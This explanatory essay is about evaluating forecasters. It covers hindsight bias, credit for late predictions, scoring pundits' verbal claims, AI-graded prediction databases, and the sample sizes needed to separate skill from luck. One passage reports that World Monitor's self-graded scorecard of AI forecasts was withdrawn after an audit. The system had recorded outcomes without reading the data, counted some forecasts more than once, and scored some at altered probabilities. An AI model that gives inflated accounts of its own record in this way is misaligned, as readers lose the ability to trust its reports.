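A forecaster who says "I was right, but too early" is also making a claim about what they originally thought, which people remember badly. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students to give probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visit to China, his visit to the Soviet Union, or both. One was that he would meet Mao at least once. After the visits, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall their probabilities, or reconstruct them if they had forgotten, and then to say which events had happened.

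For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given. The proportion was 67% among those asked to recall their forecasts after two weeks and 84% among those asked after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to recall lower probabilities, which could easily be chance.

Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the answers, which implies that a student who had given 50% to an event that happened would typically recall about 73%. Grading the remembered forecast instead of the original would improve the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.07. Tetlock's experts also remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they were and their rivals' as less accurate, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence observes that the agency's analysts seldom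 seem very surprised by events.

Psychologists call the general effect hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) separate three forms: misremembering a forecast, believing the outcome was inevitable, and believing one could have foreseen it. These forms don't always occur together. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recalled expectations moved towards the outcome, but they rated the outcome as less inevitable and less foreseeable than before.

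Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) tested hindsight bias. People who learned how a historical event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely, and they were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat this work. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, estimates averaged 61% when people judged with hindsight and 50% when they were told to judge with foresight. People who had already given a hindsight estimate also lowered it when given the foresight instructions, so they could at least partly set the outcome aside when asked. The size of the bias therefore probably depends on how researchers ask the question.

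A judge knows the outcome too. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* found that people rated the same decision as better when it turned out well, even if they agreed that the outcome shouldn't matter. Knowing the outcome can hurt an unusual forecaster as well as help one. Tschoegl and Armstrong note that a hedgehog who was wrong will look more foolish in hindsight than he was, and one who was right will look merely lucky, because the answer now seems obvious. A judge should rely on what the forecaster wrote at the time, not on either side's memory of it.

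### Knowing the cause but not the date

The timing defence can still be sound. Suppose an engineer finds that rust has destroyed half the strands in a bridge's main cable. She predicts that the bridge will fail within a year unless someone repairs it. Nobody does, and the cable snaps in the third year. She understood the cause, but the date depended on storms and heavy lorries that she couldn't predict. A town that dismissed her warning after the first year would have made a serious mistake.

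The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs on similar grounds. He argued that their strength is understanding cause and effect, so they should do better at conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reply in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that this is possible but very hard to test. If a government adopts something close to the policy and the predicted result doesn't follow, the forecaster can always say it wasn't quite the right policy. Tetlock and Gardner also found almost no evidence that experts are better or worse at predicting the conditions than the results.

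Some hedgehogs in Tetlock's study said that his questions covered too short a period, and that their theories described long-term trends. Collins answers that hedgehogs held opposing ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about those trends. That is a good reply to hedgehogs as a group, but a particular hedgehog might still be right.

Longer forecasts provide a more direct test. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined deadline ladders from 1988 and 1997, in which forecasters gave the chance that certain events would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. So specialist knowledge can help with forecasting slow developments, but a judge can't assume that it does in every field.

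### Testing the defence with likelihood ratios

To decide how much credit a forecaster deserves when an event happens late, a judge can compare how probable the delay would be if the forecaster had insight with how probable it would be otherwise. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 is evidence of insight, and one below 1 is evidence against it.

Suppose a commentator predicts a recession within a year. If the commentator has no insight, the chances of a recession follow the 15% yearly base rate from the earlier grace-period example. The figures for a commentator with insight are assumptions about what someone should expect if they understood the cause but were unsure of the date.

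| When the recession begins | With insight | Without insight | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the stated year | 30% | 15% | 2.0 |
| In the next two years | 40% | 24% | 1.7 |
| Later or never | 30% | 61% | 0.5 |

A recession in the second or third year is weak evidence that the commentator had insight, but nearly as strong as a recession in the first. If the judge initially put the probability that the commentator had insight at 25%, a recession in the first year raises it to 40%, and a later one raises it to 36%. If no recession begins in the three years, it falls to 14%.

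The probabilities in each column must add up to 100%, so if arrival within three years is evidence for insight, non-arrival must be evidence against it. A commentator who counts the arrivals but ignores the non-arrivals can appear insightful on little evidence. Suppose that, of five independently predicted events, one arrives on time, two arrive late and two don't arrive within three years. Multiplying the five ratios gives 1.3, which is hardly any evidence of insight. If the commentator claims credit for the first three and describes the other two as "still to come", the combined ratio rises to 5.6.

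The judge can update the assessment before the three years are over. When the stated year ends without a recession, the ratio is 70% divided by 85%, or about 0.8, so the judge's belief in the commentator's insight should fall slightly, from 25% to 22%. If the recession then begins in the next two years, that belief should rise above 25%.

The result also depends on how sure the commentator was about the date. Suppose the original prediction gave 80% to the stated year, 10% to the next two years and 10% to later or never. If insight means that these probabilities were right, the three ratios are 5.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and the same late recession is now evidence against insight. This more confident prediction would have earned much more credit if the recession had come on time, but it loses more when the recession is late. If the commentator later claims to have always thought a delay quite likely,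 say 40%, that contradicts the original prediction, because 40% for a delay and 80% for the stated year add up to 120%.

### What makes the defence credible

The most useful evidence is a statement, made before the deadline, that the date was uncertain. It could be a deadline ladder or a sentence such as "probably this year, but it could easily take three". A forecaster who says only afterwards that the date was approximate, as Kurzweil did when he said he had meant decades, may be telling the truth, but the judge cannot check.

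The predicted cause should also have produced the outcome. If a ship had hit the engineer's bridge in the third year and knocked it down, the collapse would have been no evidence that she understood the cable. An economist who predicted in 2018 that falling house prices would cause an American recession in 2019 deserves little credit for the one that began in February 2020, because the pandemic caused it. Roese and Vohs report that people find an outcome more predictable when they have a good story to explain it, so judges need to be careful when identifying the cause. Forecasters can help by naming intermediate steps in advance. For example, the engineer might have said that more strands would break before the cable did, and an inspector could have counted the broken strands.

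When the deadline passes, a forecaster who still believes the prediction should give a new date and a new probability. Under the table's assumptions about insight, 70% of the probability remains after the first year, and 40 points of it fall in the next two years, so the revised forecast should be a 57% chance (40/70) of a recession in that period. The judge scores this as a new forecast and leaves the original miss in the record. Someone who predicts every January that the recession will come that year changes the date but learns nothing from the misses.

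Finally, the forecaster should allow rivals the same excuse. A commentator who wants two extra years for his recession forecast should give the same to one who predicted a boom. One way to test this is to remove the names from several late or failed predictions and ask the forecaster which deserve credit. If he excuses a two-year delay only when he recognises the prediction as his own, he isn't applying a rule about timing.

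## How can a commentator who gives no probabilities be scored?

Tetlock asked his experts for probabilities, but most public predictions come without them, as when a newspaper columnist writes that the government "will surely fall by spring." A judge can still build a record from such statements and learn something about the columnist's calibration and discrimination, but has to make many choices that a forecasting site makes before anyone forecasts.

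### Building the record

The judge has to turn years of articles and broadcasts into a list of claims, without letting the outcomes influence what goes on it.

1. Define the body of work. Choose the outlets and dates before reading anything, and draw a random sample if there is too much to read.
2. Extract every checkable claim, not only the famous ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs only "the loudest" public predictions about AI, and one of the five settled by September 2026 had come true. That says little about how often the people who made them are right, because loud predictions tend to be bolder than the rest.
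3. Copy the exact words and the date, and keep every later version. According to Luu, Kurzweil predicted unbounded life expectancy by 2011 in a 2001 essay, and by 2029 in a 2016 prediction. The date moved 18 years in 15 years, which a list of his latest predictions wouldn't show.
4. Code the confidence. Sort phrases into a few levels with a fixed dictionary, and have two people code each claim separately.
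5. Attach a baseline, such as a market price from the same day, a base rate, or a simple rule like "nothing changes".
6. Judge the outcomes blind. Whoever checks what happened shouldn't know who made the claim or how confidently.
7. Publish the exclusions and the reasons for them. The researchers behind *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports but could translate the wording of only 2,013 into probabilities. Readers need to know about the other 44%, because they may have been harder questions.

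A claim that appears in five columns should count once. Otherwise a commentator's favourite prediction can dominate the record.

### What confidence words show without numbers

Suppose a columnist made 80 claims, 40 with "will" and 40 with "probably", and 28 of the "will" claims (70%) and 22 of the "probably" claims (55%) came true.

These hit rates are a rough test of calibration. Few readers would take "will" to mean 70%, so the columnist is overconfident when using it. "Probably" also looks too strong, since Wark's analysts most often read it as 75%.

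To measure discrimination, the judge can calculate the AUC by pairing each true claim with each false one and comparing their wording. The judge only has to rank the words by strength, such as "probably" below "will", without assigning them probabilities. Of the 1,500 pairs here, the true claim had the stronger word in 504 and the same word in 732. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 58%, a little better than the 50% expected from uninformative wording. Psychologists use the same measure to test how well people's confidence separates their correct answers from their mistakes, as in *Metacognition about the past and future*.

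One weakness of the measure is that columnists can score well by knowing which of their own claims are shaky, even if they know little about the world. A columnist who said "will" about 40 certainties and "probably" about 40 coin tosses, and guessed half the tosses correctly, would score 83%.

Comparing the columnist with a market price avoids this. If he says a party will win when its market price is 40%, he clearly thinks its chances are better than the price implies. If such claims come true well over 40% of the time, he knows something the price doesn't reflect. The judge needs the price from just before the columnist spoke, because later news may have moved it. The comparison also works only when it's clear whether his estimate is above or below the price. If he says "probably" when the price is 75%, it could be either. Market prices are a sensible baseline because they were well calibrated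 overall in the study of a million questions that Tabarrok discussed.

### Turning the words into numbers afterwards

To calculate a Brier score, the judge has to give each word a probability. The columnist's score depends heavily on which one.

| Reading of the words | "Will" | "Probably" | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 75% | 0.280 |
| Moderate | 85% | 65% | 0.245 |
| Weak | 75% | 60% | 0.231 |

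The columnist scores worse than a constant 50% forecast (0.25) under the strong reading and better under the other two, so any one of these scores would mostly reflect how the judge chose to convert words into probabilities. It's better to publish all three scores and draw only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

The judge should also choose the mappings before seeing the outcomes. Setting "will" to 70% and "probably" to 55% would make this columnist perfectly calibrated, but only because the judge took those figures from the record. Some words need a wider range of mappings than others. In the *Verbal probabilities* experiment, people's readings of negative phrases such as "unlikely" varied more than their readings of positive ones such as "likely".

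The problem is much smaller when an organisation fixes the meanings of its probability terms beforehand. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination. Mandel explains in Policy Options that Barnes had directed a division of Canadian intelligence analysts who used a set list of terms with recorded numbers, such as 10% for "very unlikely".

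Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, propose inferring a probability from the commentator's text and scoring it in the usual way. They tried this on fourteen documents about politics. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used readers' inferences to compare intelligence reports with a prediction market. They found that the market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth than those inferred from the reports.

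A published reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, objects that the probabilities readers attributed to the reports correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts, so the reports' scores may partly reflect those forecasts. The risk is greater with old newspaper columns, because a reader today may know the outcome and interpret "could well happen" accordingly. A judge can ask readers for their own forecasts first, then check how closely these match the probabilities they attribute to the columnist.

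### Hamilton College's study of pundits

Five students at Hamilton College in New York State followed much of this procedure in *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues). They graded 26 columnists, politicians and officials on predictions from September 2007 to December 2008, which included a US presidential election. They drew the 26 at random from a list of 56 widely read columnists and frequent guests on Sunday talk shows. They usually read 20 randomly chosen columns per columnist, and for television guests they read the transcript of every appearance, up to 20.

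Two students separately coded each person's predictions, using a dictionary that ran from 1 (cannot happen) to 5 (will happen) and treated 3 as a hedge. They left out conditional predictions whose conditions weren't met. The total was 472 predictions, according to Hamilton College's *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study*.

A prediction that leaned the right way earned one point, a hedge earned none, and a prediction that leaned the wrong way lost one. The final score was the average multiplied by ten. Paul Krugman, the economist and columnist, came first with 15 right, 1 wrong and 1 hedged, which gives (15 − 1)/17 × 10, or 8.2. The columnist Cal Thomas came last at −8.7, with 1 right and 14 wrong. The formula treats "will" and "probably" the same, so it discards most of the confidence coding.

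The students concluded that six of the 26 did significantly better than a coin flip, four did worse, and the other 16 were not clearly better or worse. The college's press release instead gives the counts as nine, two and 14, which add up to 25, not 26.

Two of the four "worse" results depend on how the students treated hedges. The columnist George Will had 18 predictions right, 14 wrong and 16 hedged. In their test, the students in effect treated his hedges as mistakes, scoring him 18 out of 48, but he was right 56% of the time when he took a side. The broadcaster Sam Donaldson had 7 right, 9 wrong and 9 hedged, which is also close to even without the hedges.

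A coin flip is a poor baseline because some predictions are easy. The students admit that many of the best scorers made "easy" predictions, such as the columnist David Brooks's claim during the financial crisis that the government would set up economic oversight. About two-thirds of all the predictions concerned the election, so supporting the winning side helped. Liberals still scored better after the students removed predictions about the November election, but they were rightly reluctant to generalise from a period that favoured one party.

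Some of the predictions probably weren't sincere. Howard Wolfson, the communications director of Hillary Clinton's campaign, kept predicting that she would win the Democratic nomination. Senator Lindsey Graham, who advised the losing candidate, John McCain, got 27 of 41 predictions wrong, partly by repeatedly predicting in different ways that McCain would win. A judge can score such claims, but they are weak evidence of what the speaker believed, so it would be reasonable to report campaign staff separately.

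### When fewer hits show more skill

Easy predictions can reverse a ranking. The table compares two imaginary commentators who each made 20 claims that an event would happen. A ticket costs the market price and pays one dollar if the event happens.

| | Safe commentator | Bold commentator |
|---|---|---|
| Market price of each event | 95% | 20% |
| Claims that came true | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Number expected from the price | 19 | 4 |
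| Result of buying a ticket on every claim | Lose $1 | Gain $4 |

The safe commentator was right more than twice as often as the bold one, but slightly less often than the market expected, so a listener who already knew the prices learned nothing useful from the safe commentator. Events the bold commentator endorsed happened 40% of the time instead of the 20% the market expected, so the endorsements were valuable even though most were wrong. Treating the bold commentator's "will" as a near-certainty would still be a mistake.

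From 2005 to 2012, the investment research firm CXO Advisory collected 6,582 public forecasts of the US stock market by 68 experts. Its founder gathered them alone, according to Kiplinger's *Which Market Gurus Get It Right the Most?*. According to CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades*, the firm compared each forecast with the later return of the S&P 500 share index and allowed for the market's usual rise. It treats a 4% rise over six months as normal, so a bullish six-month forecast counted as wrong if the index rose only 1%. On average, the experts were right 47% of the time.

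The firm excluded forecasts that were too vague, counted a forecast with both correct and incorrect elements once as right and once as wrong, and weighted all forecasts equally. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues later reanalysed the data, giving forecasts for more than nine months ahead four times the weight of those for less than a month, and specific forecasts twice the weight of less specific ones. These weights are sensible, but other sensible weights could produce a different ranking.

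CXO Advisory now also grades predictions made since 2022. By 2 December 2026, 42% of 1,222 predictions had been right, whereas always predicting a rise on the same dates would have been right 62% of the time. The firm also calculates how often calls would be right based on stance alone, which is 62% for bullish calls and 23% for bearish ones. Weighting these rates by each expert's mix of calls gives a fairer baseline.

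| Expert | Grade | Bullish calls | Right | Expected from stance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Detrick | B | 82% | 57% | 55% | +2 points |
| Linda Schurman | C | 36% | 50% | 37% | +13 points |
| Lance Roberts | D | 18% | 40% | 30% | +10 points |
| Tom Lee | D | 93% | 43% | 59% | −16 points |

Detrick has the best grade of the four, mostly because he was usually bullish while the market rose. Schurman and Roberts were right less often but did better than expected from their stance. Roberts and Lee have the same grade, although their results relative to stance differ by 26 points. Each of the four has between 28 and 79 graded calls, and many overlap in time, so these differences are only suggestive.

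The website MissedTakes ranks American football pundits by how far they outscore a naive guess for each prediction, such as that the favourite will win or that last season will repeat itself. Its *How Accurate Are NFL Experts' Predictions?* reports that predictions of who will make a team's roster average 89.6 points out of 100, while the naive guess gets 79. Super Bowl picks average only 34.3, but they are more informative because the naive guess gets 9. Lance Zierlein ranks first with an average of 67.5 points, ahead of Bill Huber with 81.8, because his margin over the naive guess is larger.

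### Dan Luu's review of futurists

Luu wanted to know which methods of long-range prediction work. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the forecasters himself. Besides Kurzweil's 7%, he found that 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions and 10% of Patrick Dixon's were accurate. None of the predictions he found from the inventor Buckminster Fuller was accurate, but there were too few to rate Fuller properly. He gave no percentage for the other four futurists because their predictions were too vague or mostly too far in the future. Readers who saw only the three percentages, without these reasons, would not know how little of the futurists' work anyone can grade.

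All the futurists did badly, so Luu added people he remembered as having better records. He found 50% accuracy for the software engineer Steve Yegge and 100% for Caplan, the economist who criticised Tetlock's choice of questions. Luu concluded that the more accurate predictors knew their subjects deeply and tended to learn from their errors, while the futurists applied a few big ideas to everything.

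That is plausible and partly matches Tetlock's findings, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Luu chose the second group because he remembered their successes, and he acknowledges this could bias the results. The percentages also lack a baseline. Caplan's 100% came mostly from very conservative predictions and from betting against people who had made bad ones. Yegge, at 50%, may have shown more foresight if his claims were harder to get right. Even a 7% hit rate would be impressive for claims that informed people had thought 1% likely, though someone who made those claims as if certain would be terribly calibrated.

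### Databases built with AI

Luu and the Hamilton students read their material themselves, which limited how much they could cover. Language models have made this work much cheaper. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) had ChatGPT grade comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Covering the front pages of December 2015 took 930 requests and cost about $60, according to his *HN Time Capsule* page.

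The Prediction Archive, a public database of tens of thousands of predictions, uses AI to find and grade claims by commentators over many decades. It ranks people by Wilson score, as Tabarrok (2026), in *The Prediction Archive*, explains after discovering that he was its top-ranked individual. The usual version of this score is the lower end of a range of plausible values for someone's true hit rate:

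Wilson score = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed hit rate, n is the number of predictions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. Someone with 9 hits out of 10 scores 60%, and someone with 160 out of 200 scores 74%. The second person ranks higher despite a lower hit rate, because 10 predictions are weak evidence. This is why Tabarrok could outrank Caplan, who was more accurate but had made fewer predictions.

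The Wilson score adjusts for small samples but not for easy questions. It gives the safe commentator in the earlier example 70% and the bold one 22%. A commentator with 30 hits out of 60 scores 38%, but can raise that to 79% by adding 140 predictions that are certain to come true. The formula also treats every prediction as independent, so restating a correct claim in different words raises the score too.

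Some of the entries aren't predictions. Tabarrok warns that the claims the AI marks as predictions sometimes seem to be about contemporary events. The same thing happened in Karpathy's *Hall of Fame*, where the top-ranked commenter received an A+ partly for being "clear-eyed about Go's runtime complexity", a judgment about the language as it already was. Such remarks inflate a forecasting record if most of them are true. A scorer can exclude them by asking whether a well-informed judge could have settled the claim on the day it was made.

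HN Predictions' *The Ledger* covers Hacker News on a larger scale. By 29 November 2026, it had extracted 14,035 forecasts from 670 discussion threads and graded 5,807. Of those graded, 41% had come true without qualification, but we can't tell whether that is good without a baseline.

The ledger also grades some forecasts before their deadlines. Among those with a period ending in 2029, it lists 162 as true, 7 as false and 3,876 as pending, so 96% of the settled ones are successes. This is surprisingly-early bias again, but it has little effect on the overall figure, which falls only from 41% to 39% without the forecasts whose periods end in 2026 or later. The bias matters more for individual users, especially those who posted mainly about the end of the decade.

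The ledger's front page matches recent news with earlier comments under the label "Predicted it", which shows how easy it is to find impressive hits in a large collection. One user wrote that Jensen Huang "will eventually return as CEO of Nvidia" a week before he did, but gave no deadline. Another predicted that Anthropic would go public in November 2026, but only a week before it did. A third said that Bitcoin would crash in 2026, but didn't define a crash.

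### Errors in automated grading

An automated system can also get the facts wrong. World Monitor, a website that publishes AI-generated forecasts about geopolitics and economics, released a scorecard of its own forecasts in July 2026. These had explicit probabilities, so they should have been easier to grade than a columnist's prose. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026), the site's founder reported a Brier score of 0.202 on 32 forecasts and promised that nobody could change a probability after publication.

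In October, an audit found that the system had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some at a probability other than the one first published. Habib withdrew the figures. The scorecard had also voided 92 of 124 resolved forecasts because their criteria were too vague to judge. Readers could see that problem because he had published the number, but they could not have detected the other errors from the score of 0.202.

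The totals sometimes give a clue that the grading is faulty. MissedTakes reports an average of exactly 0 out of 100 for 65 predictions about which players would receive certain honours, while the naive guess averages 78. A grading fault seems more likely than 65 complete failures by people who follow the sport for a living.

Random scoring errors make good and bad forecasters look more alike than they are. If a system reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, a true hit rate of 80% appears as 74%, and a true rate of 20% appears as 26%. Errors that aren't random, such as a tendency to mark famous people's vague claims as correct, could also change the forecasters' ranking.

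The best check is for people to regrade a random sample of claims from the original sources, without seeing the system's verdicts, and publish the error rate. They should check each claim's wording, date and outcome. They also need to read some passages in which the system found no predictions, because any predictions it missed won't be in its database.

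## How many predictions does it take to tell skill from luck?

Suppose a forecaster often says 70%, and a judge wants to know whether those events happen 70% of the time or only 60%. Twenty forecasts are far too few to tell, because even if the true frequency is 70%, there is a 23% chance that 12 or fewer of the 20 events (60% or less) will happen.

The usual formula for the number of forecasts needed is

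n = [(1.96√(a(1 − a)) + 0.84√(b(1 − b))) ÷ (b − a)]²,

where a is the frequency the judge wants to rule out and b is the true one. The 1.96 keeps the risk of wrongly ruling out a at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives the judge an 80% chance of ruling it out when b is true (the power).

| Frequency to rule out | True frequency | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | about 50 |
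| 60% | 70% | about 180 |
| 65% | 70% | about 700 |
| 80% | 90% | about 110 |
| 1% | 2% | about 980 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed. These figures also apply to only one stated probability. A forecaster who spread 180 forecasts evenly over nine probabilities, from 10% to 90%, would have only 20 at each.

Telling skill from luck takes many predictions because the judge never sees an event's true probability. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that each question yields a single yes or no.

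### Comparing two forecasters

A Brier score pools forecasts of every probability, so it makes better use of a short record, but luck still matters a great deal. In MacKay's example, every event in a tournament has a true probability of 50%. One player knows this, says 50% every time, and always scores 0.25. Another says 60% every time, and scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, an average of 0.26 in the long run. The second player wins if more than 55% of the events happen, which has a chance of about 16% over 100 questions and 2% over 400.

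No player in a real tournament knows the true probabilities, so MacKay also derives a test for comparing two ordinary forecasters. If their probabilities typically differ by δ, the difference between their average Brier scores over N independent questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. For forecasters who differ by about 10 percentage points, the standard deviation over 100 questions is at most about 0.01, so the gap between their scores needs to exceed about 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup tournament, which had 64 matches, by 0.002, and he concludes that he was probably lucky.

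The 0.02 threshold applies to two forecasters the judge picked in advance. A tournament winner is the best of many, so the margin has to be larger. If the average scores of 100 equally skilled players varied by luck with a standard deviation of 0.01, the leader would typically beat the group's average by about 0.025.

A fairer test is to choose the leaders on one set of questions and score them on another. The Good Judgment Project, a research tournament on world politics, called its top 2% "superforecasters". Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Individual foresight* that superforecasters were more accurate than the other participants three years in a row, which would be very unlikely by luck alone.

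### When one cause decides many questions

The calculations so far assume that the outcomes are independent. If the differences between two forecasters' scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, 16 questions are worth four, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than five. A correlation of just 0.02 reduces 180 questions to the equivalent of 39.

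The outcomes of different questions can depend on the same event. Bosse and colleagues used AI to write 1,499 questions and found no duplicates when they checked random pairs on the same topic. But 121 of the questions were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single ceasefire could settle many of them at once.

A forecaster can exploit this. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2023 answering many questions about American politics in 2025, with the presidential election at even odds. The forecaster picks a winner and answers every other question as if that candidate had already won. In the extreme case where the election decides every question, the forecaster has a 50% chance of a perfect score of 0 and a 50% chance of the worst possible score, 1. The expected score is 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 for honestly answering 50% to every question, but the forecaster is much more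 likely to finish first by gambling.

One remedy is to give related questions less weight, as Metaculus did in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasting bots. Without the weights, the same ten bots would have finished at the top, with only eighth and tenth place swapped.

### Sixteen Senate races

A November 2026 comparison shows how little a small set of related questions can establish. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the research project, sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scored its forecasters and the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races, using their probabilities from the day before the election. The forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better).

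Good Judgment published those figures before the Alaska race was decided, assuming that the Democrat, Mary Peltola, would win. If she had lost, the scores would have been 0.108 and 0.130. The original scores stand because the Associated Press called the race for her on 17 November, when she had 50.1% of first-choice votes (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

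The gap of 0.015 per race adds up to 0.24 over all 16, and the table shows where it came from. A positive number in the last column means the superforecasters scored better. Democrats won all six of the named races. The Alaska probabilities are approximate because they come from comparing the two published sets of scores.

| Race | Superforecasters' chance for the Democrat | Polymarket's | Contribution to the gap |
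|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | +0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | +0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | +0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | +0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | +0.018 |
| Alaska | about 68% | about 73% | −0.03 |
| The other ten | | | about +0.02 |

Iowa alone accounts for about two fifths of the gap, although the superforecasters gave each side a nearly 50-50 chance there. If the Republican had won Iowa, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk to about 0.004. If Republicans had also won Kansas and South Carolina, Polymarket would have led by about 0.004.

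A single national swing could have changed all three results. In the five races that contributed most to the superforecasters' lead, they gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did, and Democrats had a very good year, ending up with 56 seats. The comparison may therefore show little more than that the superforecasters were slightly more optimistic about Democrats.

MacKay's formula supports this caution. The disagreements in the six named races could give the gap a standard deviation of 0.011 if the races were independent, and 0.018 if they all moved together. A gap of 0.015 isn't unusual in either case. The result is mild evidence that the superforecasters are better than the market, but they would need similar leads over several elections to show it.

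### Different questions

Good Judgment at least scored both sources on the same races. When people have answered different questions, the judge has to adjust for difficulty.

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a common adjustment for question difficulty. The judge takes a forecaster's score on each question, subtracts the average score of everyone who answered it, and divides the result by the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose an easy question has an average score of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while a hard one has an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A forecaster who scores 0.02 on the easy question and 0.30 on the hard one is one standard deviation better than average on both. The adjusted score depends on who else took part, as Metaculus's Peer score does.

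Item response theory, a more elaborate method from exam design, estimates each forecaster's skill together with how informative each question is. A question that almost everybody gets right can identify a very weak forecaster but can't separate a good one from an excellent one.

Forecasters who choose their own questions can skip the ones they find difficult, and they may answer too few for a reliable average. In Metaculus's spring tournament, one bot had one of the five best averages but answered only 51 of the 297 scored questions. It placed 41st because Metaculus ranks by total score, which rewards participation as well as accuracy. A judge should therefore report the number of questions answered beside the average.

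### Forecasts made at different times

A forecast made the day before an election is easier than one made months earlier, even on the same question. A week before the Kansas forecasts that Good Judgment scored, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 38%. If Good Judgment had scored that earlier day instead, Kansas would have contributed about eight times as much to the gap between the superforecasters' score and Polymarket's.

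Tournaments often score each forecaster's current forecast every day and average the results. Suppose a question is open for ten days and the event happens. Ann says 40% for the first five days and 80% for the last five, so her daily score is 0.36 and then 0.04, for an average of 0.20. Bob makes no forecast until the sixth day, then says 80% for the rest. If only the days with a forecast count, he scores 0.04 and beats Ann, even though he gave no forecast when the question was hardest.

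Some studies fill in the missing days with the group's average forecast. If that average was 50% for the first five days, Bob's score becomes 0.145. He still beats Ann, so waiting can be an advantage even with this correction.

Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, propose a Quality Score that gives the maximum penalty for every day without a forecast. It also gives more weight to later errors, because more information is available by then. On the 0-to-1 scale,

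Quality Score = Σ(√t × s_t) ÷ Σ√t,

where t counts the days since the question opened and s_t is the squared error on day t, or 1 if there is no forecast. Their example has four people and a question that is open for two days, after which the event happens.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Ordinary Brier score | Quality Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| No forecast | 75% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
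| No forecast | 25% | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The ordinary score doesn't depend on who answered first. The new one ranks the early forecaster higher in both pairs, including the pair who were wrong, because an early mistake is more excusable than a late one. But much of the difference comes from the penalty for not forecasting. The second person could have cut their score from 0.45 to 0.14 by entering an uninformative 50% on the first day.

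The weights also give a worse score to people who are right early and then change their minds than to people who start out wrong and correct themselves. Someone who said 75% and then 25% would score 0.36, while someone who said 25% and then 75% would score 0.27. Schuler and colleagues (2025) defend this order by arguing that early accuracy followed by late error was probably luck. That is reasonable for measuring skill, but a reader who wants early warnings might prefer to give the first days more weight.

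The 2025 paper compares several such scores on data from 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. It recommends a version whose weights rise linearly, partly because that version gave superforecasters better scores than the alternatives. This is weak support, since the tournament had chosen the superforecasters by their ordinary Brier scores. The paper also reports that training in probability and working in teams, which earlier studies found to improve accuracy, may not improve foresight on the new measure.

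Any daily average also needs a rule for questions that close as soon as the event happens. Metaculus, for example, counts the remaining days as zero.

### Finding skilled forecasters sooner

The Good Judgment Project usually needed about nine months and more than 100 questions to pick its superforecasters. That is too slow for an organiser who needs good forecasters now, or whose questions won't resolve for years.

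One way to save time is to score people against the crowd's combined forecast before the outcome is known. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* sets out the theory of using such a proxy for the outcome. In the simplest version, the penalty is the squared distance between a person's forecast and the crowd's.

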